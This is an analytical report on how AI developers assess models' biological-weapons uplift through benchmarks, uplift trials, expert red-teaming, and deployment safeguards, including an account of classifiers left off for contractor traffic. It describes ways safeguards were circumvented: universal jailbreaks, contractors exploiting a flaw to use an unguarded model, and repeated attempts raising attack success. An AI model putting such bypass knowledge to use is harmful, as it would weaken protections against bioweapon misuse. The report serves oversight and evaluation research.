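By late 2026, developers could defend few new models this way. The lowest scores among Reflection AI's 13 models were 48.3% on HPCT and 43.2% on MBCT, well above the expert references of 31% and 33%. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every expert on all four of its question sets. Meta's coding model was an exception, at 23.8% on VCT against 22% for the experts, with a margin of error of about six points. Meta described this score as roughly level with the experts' but based its conclusion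 on a comparison with other models.

Google DeepMind's June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave results for six multiple-choice tests: an early version of VCT, three sections of LAB-Bench, and the chemistry and biology parts of WMDP. It compared the model only with earlier Gemini models and left out human scores. Readers could see that the new model was somewhat better than the old ones, but without human scores they could not tell whether any of the models was good enough to worry about.

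Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications to Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six tests. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three. This comparison gives quite a different impression of a model that Google DeepMind had judged to be below its threshold.

Reed and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. The experts took VCT in the select-all-correct format, while Gemini took the easier version with a single right answer. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, higher than the experts' 22.1% on the harder format. The VCT result therefore doesn't show that Gemini was better than a virologist, and if it is one of the three wins, only two remain. The broader finding still holds, because the report left out a comparison that readers needed.

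### No large gain over an earlier model

Once a model has outscored the experts, a developer can argue instead that it is not much better than an earlier model that turned out to be acceptable. For example, OpenAI notes that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.5 Pro on its biological tests, as expected for a model without special training in virology. Such a comparison can be strong evidence if the older model has been in use for a long time and the test can detect a difference between the two models.

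In its April 2025 report on o3, OpenAI used the single-answer format of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1, which suggested no progress in virology. SecureBio later tested both models in the select-all-correct format, where o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Better models probably no longer scored higher in the easier single-answer format, so the equal scores could not rule out an improvement.

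SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI released the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, so OpenAI had not ignored its advice. The report stated that the VCT test was single-answer but did not warn readers that the format might affect the comparison. For ProtocolQA, it clearly explained that OpenAI had changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* concluded that o3 did not reach OpenAI's High threshold. Nothing suggests that this conclusion depended on the tie with o1, but a reader who relied on the tie would have been misled.

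Meta's own tests show that question format can make a large difference to scores. Meta gave four models questions about laboratory work with biological agents in two formats. The models scored between 69.5% and 76.5% when one answer was right, and between 28.7% and 42.2% when several could be. A developer could therefore report accurate figures and still make its model look weak by choosing the second format, or make two models look more alike by choosing the first.

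Even when the test is sensitive, small gains from one model to the next can add up. In a hypothetical example, a developer judges that a model that scores 30% on a 100-question test is acceptable, and each of its next five models scores eight points higher than the one before. Scores in the middle of the range must differ by about 14 points for the difference to be statistically significant, so the developer can truthfully report no significant gain each time. The fifth new model scores 70%, but the only absolute score anyone has judged acceptable is 30%.

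The accepted level can rise under this procedure, but nothing in the procedure lowers it. Developers can guard against this by using a fixed baseline, as Anthropic does with its 2023 baseline for novel weapons, or by periodically repeating the full assessment without reference to the last model. Gains large enough to detect can also arrive quickly. GPT-5.5 already exceeded every expert score on SecureBio's question sets when SecureBio tested it in April 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, released to its first users in June, scored nine points higher on World-Class Biology.

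Developers of open-weight models use a version of this argument in which the comparison is with other companies' models. Meta concluded that its coding model was unlikely to add risk because it did no better than three open models from 2025, the best of which scored 40.7% on VCT and 48.1% on HPCT. In Reflection AI's comparison six months later, the best scores were 56.4% and 61%. A model that scored 50% on VCT would have stood out in Meta's comparison and looked ordinary in Reflection AI's. (Meta's comparison models were already old, which exaggerates the speed of the change, and the VCT questions differed slightly.)

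Comparisons with other developers' models address only the risk that one release adds. If every developer checks only that its model isn't ahead of the others, all the models can exceed a dangerous level of capability together.

### Failing one step of a longer task

A developer may also argue that a model cannot carry an attacker through the whole process because it fails at some stage. Google DeepMind argued this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing that the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". Taken literally, that wording would also fit a model that got most users through most of the difficult stages.

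A model's failures are less reassuring when an attacker can make several attempts. In the Fragment Design test, Reflection AI's model Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts, or 82%, which ranked it eleventh of 13. But it had three tries at each target and solved all ten at least once. On Screening Evasion, Beam's average score was 27.9%, but it rose to 51.6% when only the best of its three attempts at each target counted.

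If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.3, that is 66% after three attempts and 97% after ten. An attacker benefits from this only if he can tell which attempt worked. This may take almost no effort for a design made on a computer, if there is a reliable automatic check. For a laboratory step, he may have to run the experiment each time, in which case a 30% success rate could still be a serious obstacle.

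A model that has a capability can also fail a benchmark because it refuses or lacks tools. One of Beam's five failures on Fragment Design was a refusal. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol declined the highest-level planning steps in a protein-design test. It also found that the release version refused Screening Evasion altogether, while a version without refusal training set a new record on it. Laurent and colleagues found that access to web search and code execution greatly improved results on DNA-sequence tasks and made the models' scores much more similar, so a model that fails without tools may succeed with software that any biologist has.

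At the higher threshold, failure on a long task is even weaker evidence, because the imagined attackers are experts. SecureBio's specialists concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol gave "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, although a person still had to make up for its limited judgement. A team of recent PhDs could probably do that, even if a novice might not be able to. If such a team used the model as an adviser, it would matter more whether the model could do the part the team can't, which a score for completing the whole task unaided doesn't measure.

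Most benchmarks cover only part of what an attack involves. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) object that existing tests largely leave out the non-biological parts of an attack, ignore differences in attackers' abilities, and almost always measure right answers rather than uplift. They also warn against assuming that results on harmless stand-in organisms carry over to real weapons agents, about which the published information is different. Meta's private tests use such stand-ins because testing on the real agents would itself be hazardous.

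### Explaining why a strong score is safe

Critics in June 2025 complained that the leading companies were publishing strong results and then concluding that their models were safe, without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 was a clear example. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats" and noted that one of its biology tests was close to saturation. On most of the other tests, o3 matched or beat the experts. OpenAI did not explain what kept the model below the threshold or which result would have put it over.

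The same critics found Google DeepMind's reasoning just as hard to follow. Since it gave no human scores, outsiders could not tell whether it believed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was weaker than an expert, or that the model was safe even though it was stronger. Anthropic published more, including thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests decided the outcome. It defended its judgement on Claude Sonnet 4 partly by noting that the model was weaker than Claude Opus 4. This doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was below the misuse threshold, especially since Anthropic had been unable to rule out that Opus 4 was above it. Anthropic had also warned, for an earlier model, that its LAB-Bench test was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out risk, but it did not repeat the warning for Claude 4.

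Epoch AI, writing the same month, was more sympathetic to the companies' difficulty. It pointed out that no question set tests manual skill or access to a laboratory, the two obstacles that sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons consider most important. On this view, a company could reasonably believe that a model with excellent scores was still not dangerous. It would then need other evidence, such as trials with people, and would have to explain that its conclusion no longer relied on the benchmarks.

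In what they have published, the companies say that no single score is decisive. OpenAI also describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Google DeepMind referred to open-ended red-teaming as well as the six tests, but did not publish what the red-teamers found. Reed and colleagues accept such overall judgements but want developers to pre-register some results they would treat as indicative, without being bound by them. They sent their assessments to the three companies' safety teams before publication and invited objections.

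Later reports fixed some of the narrower problems. OpenAI's tests for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 include a virology test in which several answers can be right, the kind of format that had revealed the difference between o1 and o3. Meta reports margins of error, as well as human scores for the three SecureBio tests it used. Reflection AI gives the date of each SecureBio question set it used, explains how it counted refusals where it tracked them, and describes the limits of each test. The largest change was that OpenAI, in *ChatGPT agent*, also from 2025, stopped arguing that its scores showed the model to be below High and applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

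Developers still give little explanation of why a high score is compatible with low risk. Reflection AI rated Beam as having a "Limited effect" on biological-weapons risk, although Beam came first of 13 models on HPCT, with almost twice the expert reference score, and tied for third on VCT. The company cautions that question-answering doesn't show whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow or improve a user's results. That is correct, but it would be true whatever Beam scored, so it can't be the reason for rating Beam's effect as limited.

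## What do uplift trials and expert red-teaming add?

The thresholds concern what people can do with a model's help, but a benchmark tests the model alone. An uplift trial measures the help itself by giving the same task to people with and without the model. In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model at length and judge how useful it would be to an attacker. Developers publish far fewer of these studies than benchmark scores, probably because they take so much of people's time. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a tally covering seven developers, lists only one uplift trial, run by Anthropic. (The tally seems to cover only recent models, since Epoch AI mentions an earlier trial for Meta's Llama 3.)

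### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers first recruit people who resemble the attackers in the threat model. For the lower threshold, these might be science students with little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assign them to two groups, so that the most talented people are unlikely to all end up in one group, and give everyone the same task. The control group can use the internet, and the other group can also use the model, often a "helpful-only" version without refusal training. Graders then score everyone's work, ideally without knowing who had the model.

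The difference between the groups is the effect size, which researchers can express in several ways. Suppose 25% of the control group and 63% of the model group complete a task:

- The ratio of success rates is 0.63 / 0.25, or about 2.5.
- The difference is 38 percentage points.
- The odds ratio is (0.63 / 0.37) ÷ (0.25 / 0.75), or about 5.1.

The odds ratio divides each group's chance of success by its chance of failure, then takes the ratio of the two results. It is close to the ordinary ratio of success rates when success is rare, but much further from 1 when success is common. A claim that a model makes people "five times better" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say which measure they used.

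An uplift trial tests what the thresholds describe more directly than a benchmark does. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make a weapon, and a trial can recruit such people, give some of them the model and compare them with others who don't have it. A benchmark can't show whether a novice would know what to ask the model or notice a wrong answer. But the trial's task, usually a written plan or harmless laboratory work, only stands in for making a weapon, and the developer still has to decide how much help is "significant".

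### Anthropic's planning trials

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. It hired the participants through two outside firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the main steps. The control group averaged 25% and the group using Opus 4 averaged 63%, a ratio Anthropic reported as 2.53. A group using the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, for a ratio of 1.70.

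Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Both models' ratios were under 2.8. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the lower threshold, but that Opus 4 was too close to it to draw the same conclusion.

Anthropic gave little justification for the two ratios. In its earlier report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it attributed them to a "threat analysis" of what uplift in a real-world trial would mean, but did not set out the analysis. It then applied the same ratios to written plans. It considered this conservative because a real attacker also needs practical skill, materials and persistence, so the uplift measured on plans should overstate the uplift in a real attack.

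Epoch AI pointed out that five times the control group's 25% would be 125%, and that Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100%. If they couldn't, the highest possible ratio was 4, so no model could have reached the fivefold level that Anthropic called a significant risk. Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it would also have required a score above 100%. It may instead mean an average score of 80%, which Anthropic had pre-registered for 3.7 Sonnet as a sign of dangerous capability.

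Whether reusing the ratios was conservative depends on what a rubric score measures. If an attack has four necessary steps and the scores are the chances of getting each one right, the chance of getting all four right would rise from 0.4% in the control group to about 16% with Opus 4, a factor of about 40. But every participant's plan contained critical failures, so possibly none of the plans would have worked, with or without the model.

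The groups were also small. If Anthropic's margins of error are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% intervals are roughly 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4's ratio and 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4's. Only Sonnet 4's interval stays below 2.8, which fits the two verdicts.

The ratio also depends on the rubric. Anthropic originally reported about 2.1 for 3.7 Sonnet, but the ratio was 1.53 on an updated version of Deloitte's rubric. That drop is about twice the gap between Opus 4's result and the 2.8 mark, yet Anthropic kept its marks at 2.8 and 5.

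Averages can also hide the highest scores, which matter more than the average to a developer concerned about a single successful attack. In the 3.7 Sonnet trial, Anthropic's own employees averaged 57% with the model, but one of them wrote a plan that scored 91%.

Anthropic's later trials focused on the higher threshold, so they used biologists with PhD-level training instead of novices. Graders also paid more attention to errors that would make a plan fail. *Section 2*, part of a third-party summary of Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from a virology trial. Participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. They made more errors with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, so a difference of about one error may be due to chance or to who took part.

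In another trial, participants planned a catastrophic biological scenario. *CB Threat Models* reports, from the same summary, that expert graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted by the model and credibly executable. A single dangerous plan is enough to fail this criterion, so it suits the threat better than an average score does. But the graders had to judge from the text alone whether a plan would work.

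### Trials in a real laboratory

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial the company ran in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The trial found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, so Claude had little room to help. Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger study with the non-profit Sentinel Bio through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

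The same two organisations funded a trial in the summer of 2025, which is probably that study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and they had to work out which of the stocked materials to use.

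Of the participants, 77 could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, on this group's devices and on the network. The people assessing the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

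Only four people with the models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). With nine successes in total, the result is too imprecise to show that the models did not help. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit a model that cuts a novice's chance of success to a quarter about as well as one that multiplies it by 2.6.

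Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. The rates they observed were much lower, and they calculated that at those rates their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial, they combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that the AI models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the result is consistent with the models giving no help. But whether the trial rules out a threshold depends on the top of the interval. The trial rules out a threshold of a fivefold increase in success, at least for these tasks and models, but not a threshold of a doubling. Anthropic's lower mark of 2.8 is only just above the interval.

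Other results suggest the models helped a little. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also finished that task about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of them the model group had the higher completion rate.

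Some of the participants' difficulties had little to do with manual skill. The models often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and a novice would struggle to notice these errors. Two-fifths of the group with the models never uploaded an image for one to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Better models could fix the sequence errors, and people will probably get better at using models, so Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of worst-case risk. The study also left out much of an attacker's work. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of completing one continuous project.

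### Help with work on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects when novices worked only on computers. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternately with and without models. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, took on longer tasks, usually one each, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The questions came from eight sets, including VCT, HPCT and MBCT.

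Participants' accuracy rose from about 5% without the models to just over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. Even that ratio isn't directly comparable with the laboratory trial's estimate of 1.4, because the trial measured whether participants completed laboratory tasks, not whether they answered questions correctly.

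| Trial | Participants | Task | Result without the model | Result with the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Groups of 8–10 | Written acquisition plan | 25% average score | 63% average score |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% completed all three | 5.2% completed all three |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and design tasks on a computer | About 5% accuracy | Just over 17% accuracy |

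On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with models did better than experts using the internet. On VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and novices without models 5.1%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues say they gave their own participants ample time. If the novices had longer, the comparison slightly favours them.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On MBCT, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%. An uplift trial therefore measures both the model's ability and people's skill at using it. If a developer relies on a small measured uplift, that result may partly reflect the participants' inexperience with AI, which is unlikely to last.

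The models gave no clear benefit on one long virology task, where participants scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The researchers suspect that giving everyone the key scientific paper removed the need to search for it, a step the models could have helped with. The result is also hard to interpret because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

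### Expert red-teaming

Deloitte staff with experience in biosecurity spent three days in long conversations with the standard and helpful-only versions of Claude Opus 4. They worked through weapons development scenarios, looking for places where the model would help an attacker past an obstacle and places where its mistakes would stop the attacker. Anthropic asked them for a detailed report on whether releasing the model without its stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm, but did not set a pass mark.

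The experts found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. They thought Sonnet 4 was somewhat better than earlier models, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made errors that would have caused many attackers to fail. Anthropic considered these opinions together with the uplift trial and the automated tests, but had no published rule for how to weight them.

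The lack of a rule matters most when experts disagree. Some of the specialists who tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet thought it made too many critical errors for an attack to succeed, while others stressed how much its knowledge had improved. Anthropic concluded that the model was still far enough below the lower threshold to keep its existing safeguards, but warned that the next model might not be. Another company could have drawn a more cautious conclusion from the same opinions.

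Expert red-teaming can reveal failures of judgement that a multiple-choice test would miss. Someone planning real work has to come up with the options that a multiple-choice question supplies, and drop the ones that won't work. *CB Threat Models* reports that Mythos Preview tended to choose needlessly complicated approaches and was bad at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. These weaknesses matter for the higher threshold because a scarce specialist is valuable largely for knowing which approach to pursue. An expert can also change the scenario during a conversation to see whether the model adapts.

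The method depends heavily on a few people. MCNAIR notes that Anthropic's verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1 may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. If a quarter of qualified specialists would notice a particular danger, the chance that three chosen at random would all miss it is about 42% (0.75³), compared with less than 6% for ten. MCNAIR agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but worries that evaluations this slow will become impractical as models improve faster.

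Expert red-teaming also has no control group, so a red-teamer may find an answer impressive without knowing whether an attacker could have found the same information online. Experts know which questions to ask and can correct a model's mistakes, so they may overestimate how much it would help a novice. They could also underestimate this, because advice that seems obvious to a virologist may be what a beginner lacks.

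Using the same firm for several tests makes the evidence less independent. Deloitte staff red-teamed Opus 4, graded the uplift trial, wrote a set of questions about bioweapons and helped develop the longer virology tasks. If they were wrong about which stage of an attack is hardest, that mistake could affect all four results. Hiring different specialists for each test would reduce this risk, but people with the right experience are scarce.

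### Planning help and hands-on skill

Written exercises do not test manual skill or access to a laboratory, which sceptics consider the main obstacles to making a biological weapon. A novice with an excellent plan might still contaminate the samples, or attract attention while buying equipment. Anthropic accepts that written trials are much weaker evidence than real-world trials would be. The contrast between the planning and laboratory trials also seems to support the sceptics.

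However, the laboratory trials give only mixed support for the idea that hands-on skill is the main obstacle. All eight people in Anthropic's pilot did well, including those who had only the internet, though the tasks were basic. Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but over half of the internet group succeeded. Far fewer participants than expected assembled DNA or produced a virus. For DNA assembly, at least, part of the problem was choosing the right sequences and materials, which is closer to planning than to manual skill.

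An attack also requires planning outside the laboratory. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), the researcher David Manheim discusses Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995. The cult made the nerve agent but did not work out where and how to release it, and the attack killed 14 people when it could have killed many more. Jasper Götting of SecureBio says in the same article that researchers understand this operational side of an attack less well than laboratory work. A trial confined to laboratory tasks would miss any help a model gave with this planning.

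Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, so a planning exercise is better suited to ruling out a capability than to confirming it. Participants' failure to write a workable plan is informative only if they tried hard and two days was long enough. If they succeed, the developer can still argue that they would fail in the laboratory, but it then needs laboratory evidence about a comparable model. Participants in the 2025 trial used models such as Opus 4 and o3, and the results came out in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models. Epoch AI suggests that developers could run such trials perhaps every six months if running one for every release is too expensive.

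The sceptics' objection is weaker at the higher threshold, where the imagined team already has laboratory skills and mainly lacks a specialist's judgement about what to try. A planning exercise with trained biologists tests something close to that judgement. A laboratory trial with experts would be better evidence, but the experts would have to attempt something they couldn't already do, and the closer the task came to developing a novel weapon, the harder the trial would be to run safely.

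## Why did developers stop claiming to be below the lower threshold?

In Anthropic's planning trial, Claude Opus 4 stayed under the ratio the company had set as acceptable. Anthropic still applied ASL-3 protections when it released the model in May 2025, because it was no longer willing to say that the model was below the lower threshold. Within about three months, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their strongest models might be able to help someone make a biological weapon.

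### The decisions of 2025

Anthropic explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next flagship model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted them ready in time and expected to need practice in running them. That next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, and some outside red-teamers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3.

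When Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Opus 4, it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them, according to its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*. It said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Its policy at the time required the protections both when a model had reached the threshold and when Anthropic had not yet shown that the model was sufficiently far below it, so activating them did not mean that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

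In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks for a user. The *ChatGPT agent system card* said OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach" and would treat the launch as High. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, this was the first time OpenAI had done so. On 7 August, OpenAI repeated the wording almost exactly in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), where it applied the decision to gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model in the GPT-5 system, and did not mention the faster gpt-5-main.

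Google DeepMind still judged Gemini 2.5 Pro to be below its threshold in June. That summer, it joined xAI in conceding that its most powerful model might have dangerous biological capabilities that would help extremists more than states.

Press coverage tended to blur the difference between saying that a model "has crossed" a threshold and saying that this "cannot be ruled out". Semafor's headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), goes further than OpenAI's own statement. Some researchers, however, thought the companies were too tentative. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". But the thresholds concern uplift, which is how much a model adds to what users could do without it.

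Rising scores explain part of the change. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that within a year Claude had gone from scoring below world-class virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test to comfortably beating them. Another reason was probably the time needed to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic says that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine which side it is on. Waiting for an answer would have delayed the launch, perhaps for months, so companies could instead treat the model as above the threshold as a precaution and release it with the question still open.

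Anthropic has since become less tentative. In August 2026 it wrote that its assessments of Claude Fable 5 "show" that the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

### What replaces the claim of incapability

To claim that a model is incapable, a developer has to show that the model wouldn't help an attacker much, even one with full use of it. Under precautionary treatment, the developer assumes the model would help and has to show that attackers can't get that help, whether through the product, by stealing the weights, or through someone with less restricted access.

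A claim that a model is incapable also usually weakens gradually, whereas a claim about its safeguards can suddenly become false if an engineer changes a setting. Capability tests would not reveal that change.

Anthropic's policy set seven conditions for the safeguards on a deployed model. Anthropic had to map how an attacker might misuse the model, build several layers of defence, test them with red-teamers, repair breaches quickly, monitor the system, control any exemptions for trusted users, and make sure the same held where partner companies hosted the model.

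Classifiers are the main safeguard in the product itself. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into prohibited, permissible but relevant to weapons, and clearly harmless. It generated artificial conversations of each kind and used them to train language models as classifiers. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

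Experts told Anthropic that AI would add to the risk mostly by helping with long processes over many interactions. Anthropic therefore focused its classifiers on stopping "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get past both the model's refusals and the classifiers, and accepted that a user might still extract an isolated fact. When it finds such a jailbreak, it aims to reinforce the classifiers within days to weeks, which is fast enough if an attacker needs the model's help for months. Mowshowitz doubts that attackers always need help for that long, since one stuck at a single bottleneck might get past it with one good answer.

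Slower monitoring programs look for what the classifiers missed, but they can't interrupt a conversation in progress. Access control is for legitimate scientists whose work resembles misuse. Anthropic checks an organisation's legitimacy, security and record of following the rules, and can then exempt it from some classifiers while continuing to monitor it.

Anthropic pays outsiders to try to break its classifiers. They and other testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic says it knows how to fix. Its policy required red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get consistent, dangerous help, but did not specify how many hours of testing were enough or what result would count as a failure. Critics had found much the same weakness in the capability tests. The policy also required Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would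 show that the risk was within the accepted range. To show how its measures met this condition, Anthropic listed its monitoring programmes without giving a figure, and referred readers to a separate report for the fuller case.

Anthropic says it added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. These include requiring a second person's approval for access and limiting outgoing data, which makes a large file slow to steal. In a hypothetical case, if the weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and only one gigabyte an hour could leave the system unnoticed, the theft would take about six weeks.

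Anthropic claimed protection against criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not against states that target it specifically. It also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. It had added that exclusion to its policy shortly before Opus 4 made the standard binding. The exclusion probably covers many employees, and an outside hacker who takes over one of their accounts gains that employee's access. The second approval makes this harder, but a criminal group that can compromise one employee might also be able to compromise two.

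What the four companies published in 2025 varied a great deal:

| Company | On misuse through the product | On theft of the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A description of each layer and a separate report on how well the safeguards held up | Which attackers it did and did not claim to stop, with a selection of the controls |
| OpenAI | An outline of a plan based on classifiers, with some evidence of robustness | A statement that it had sufficiently reduced the risk, with little detail and no list of attackers |
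| Google DeepMind | Almost nothing, not even whether classifiers block harmful answers | A claim to meet level 2 on RAND's five-level scale |
| xAI | A statement that it had filters, without saying how they work, and very low rates of harmful answers in its own tests | A statement that "a motivated non-state actor" could not steal the model, without supporting evidence |

None of this amounted to a complete safety case. Google DeepMind's security claim was believable but modest, since level 2 is not designed to keep out organised criminals. xAI claimed considerably more but gave readers no way to check it. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence, for its detailed report and for its extensive outside testing.

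### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic published the most about its safeguards and also provided the clearest example of how they can fail. Its biological classifiers did not run on 133 million contractor conversations. The gap began in May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, and still existed that September, when the company wrote publicly that it applied them to the Opus 4 family.

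The contractors talked with models and rated them to provide human feedback. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this access, and most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers in the lower threshold's threat model. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor before April 2026.

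A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic had described its offline monitoring as a backstop for the classifiers, but the monitors had no record to examine. This undermines the usual case for layered defences, which relies on the layers failing independently. If classifiers miss 10% of dangerous conversations and later monitoring independently misses 10% of those, only 1% get past both, but all of them get past wherever one setting disables both layers.

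Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 screen the raw transcripts of everything the contractors had written. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

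The review is reasonable but incomplete evidence that nothing terrible happened. Anthropic acknowledges that a red-teaming job would have suited an attacker, because red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions, but staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If one of the 378 had been a real attempt, a random sample of 30 would have had about an 8% chance of including it. The review also depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations.

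In light of the disclosure, Anthropic now says that its February 2026 risk rating for non-novel weapons should have been "low" instead of "very low", and that it had not considered the human feedback platforms as a place where misuse could happen. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, calls the revised rating a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The February estimate was wrong because Anthropic had misjudged who could use the models without the classifiers, not how capable they were.

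Red-teaming and bug bounties would not have caught this, because they test whether someone can beat a classifier that is running. Mowshowitz says that if someone told him they had got round Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided them altogether. In a second incident, which Anthropic discovered in April 2026 after an outside tip, a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models they weren't supposed to use. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers to block misuse. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

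A convincing safeguards argument therefore needs evidence of coverage as well as robustness. It should show what share of traffic the classifiers run on, who is exempt, and what would alert the company if the classifiers stopped running. In its 2025 account, Anthropic said that its classifiers were consistent across partners' environments, but gave no figure for the traffic they covered. The company now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. Other developers may have such problems too. The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable, which could mean that their safeguards ran properly or that nobody has looked.

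Monitoring has the same limitation even when it works. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked all the malicious activity it had identified on its platforms (Associated Press, 2026), but readers can infer little from this about how much it missed.

### Does precaution let companies avoid explaining their evidence?

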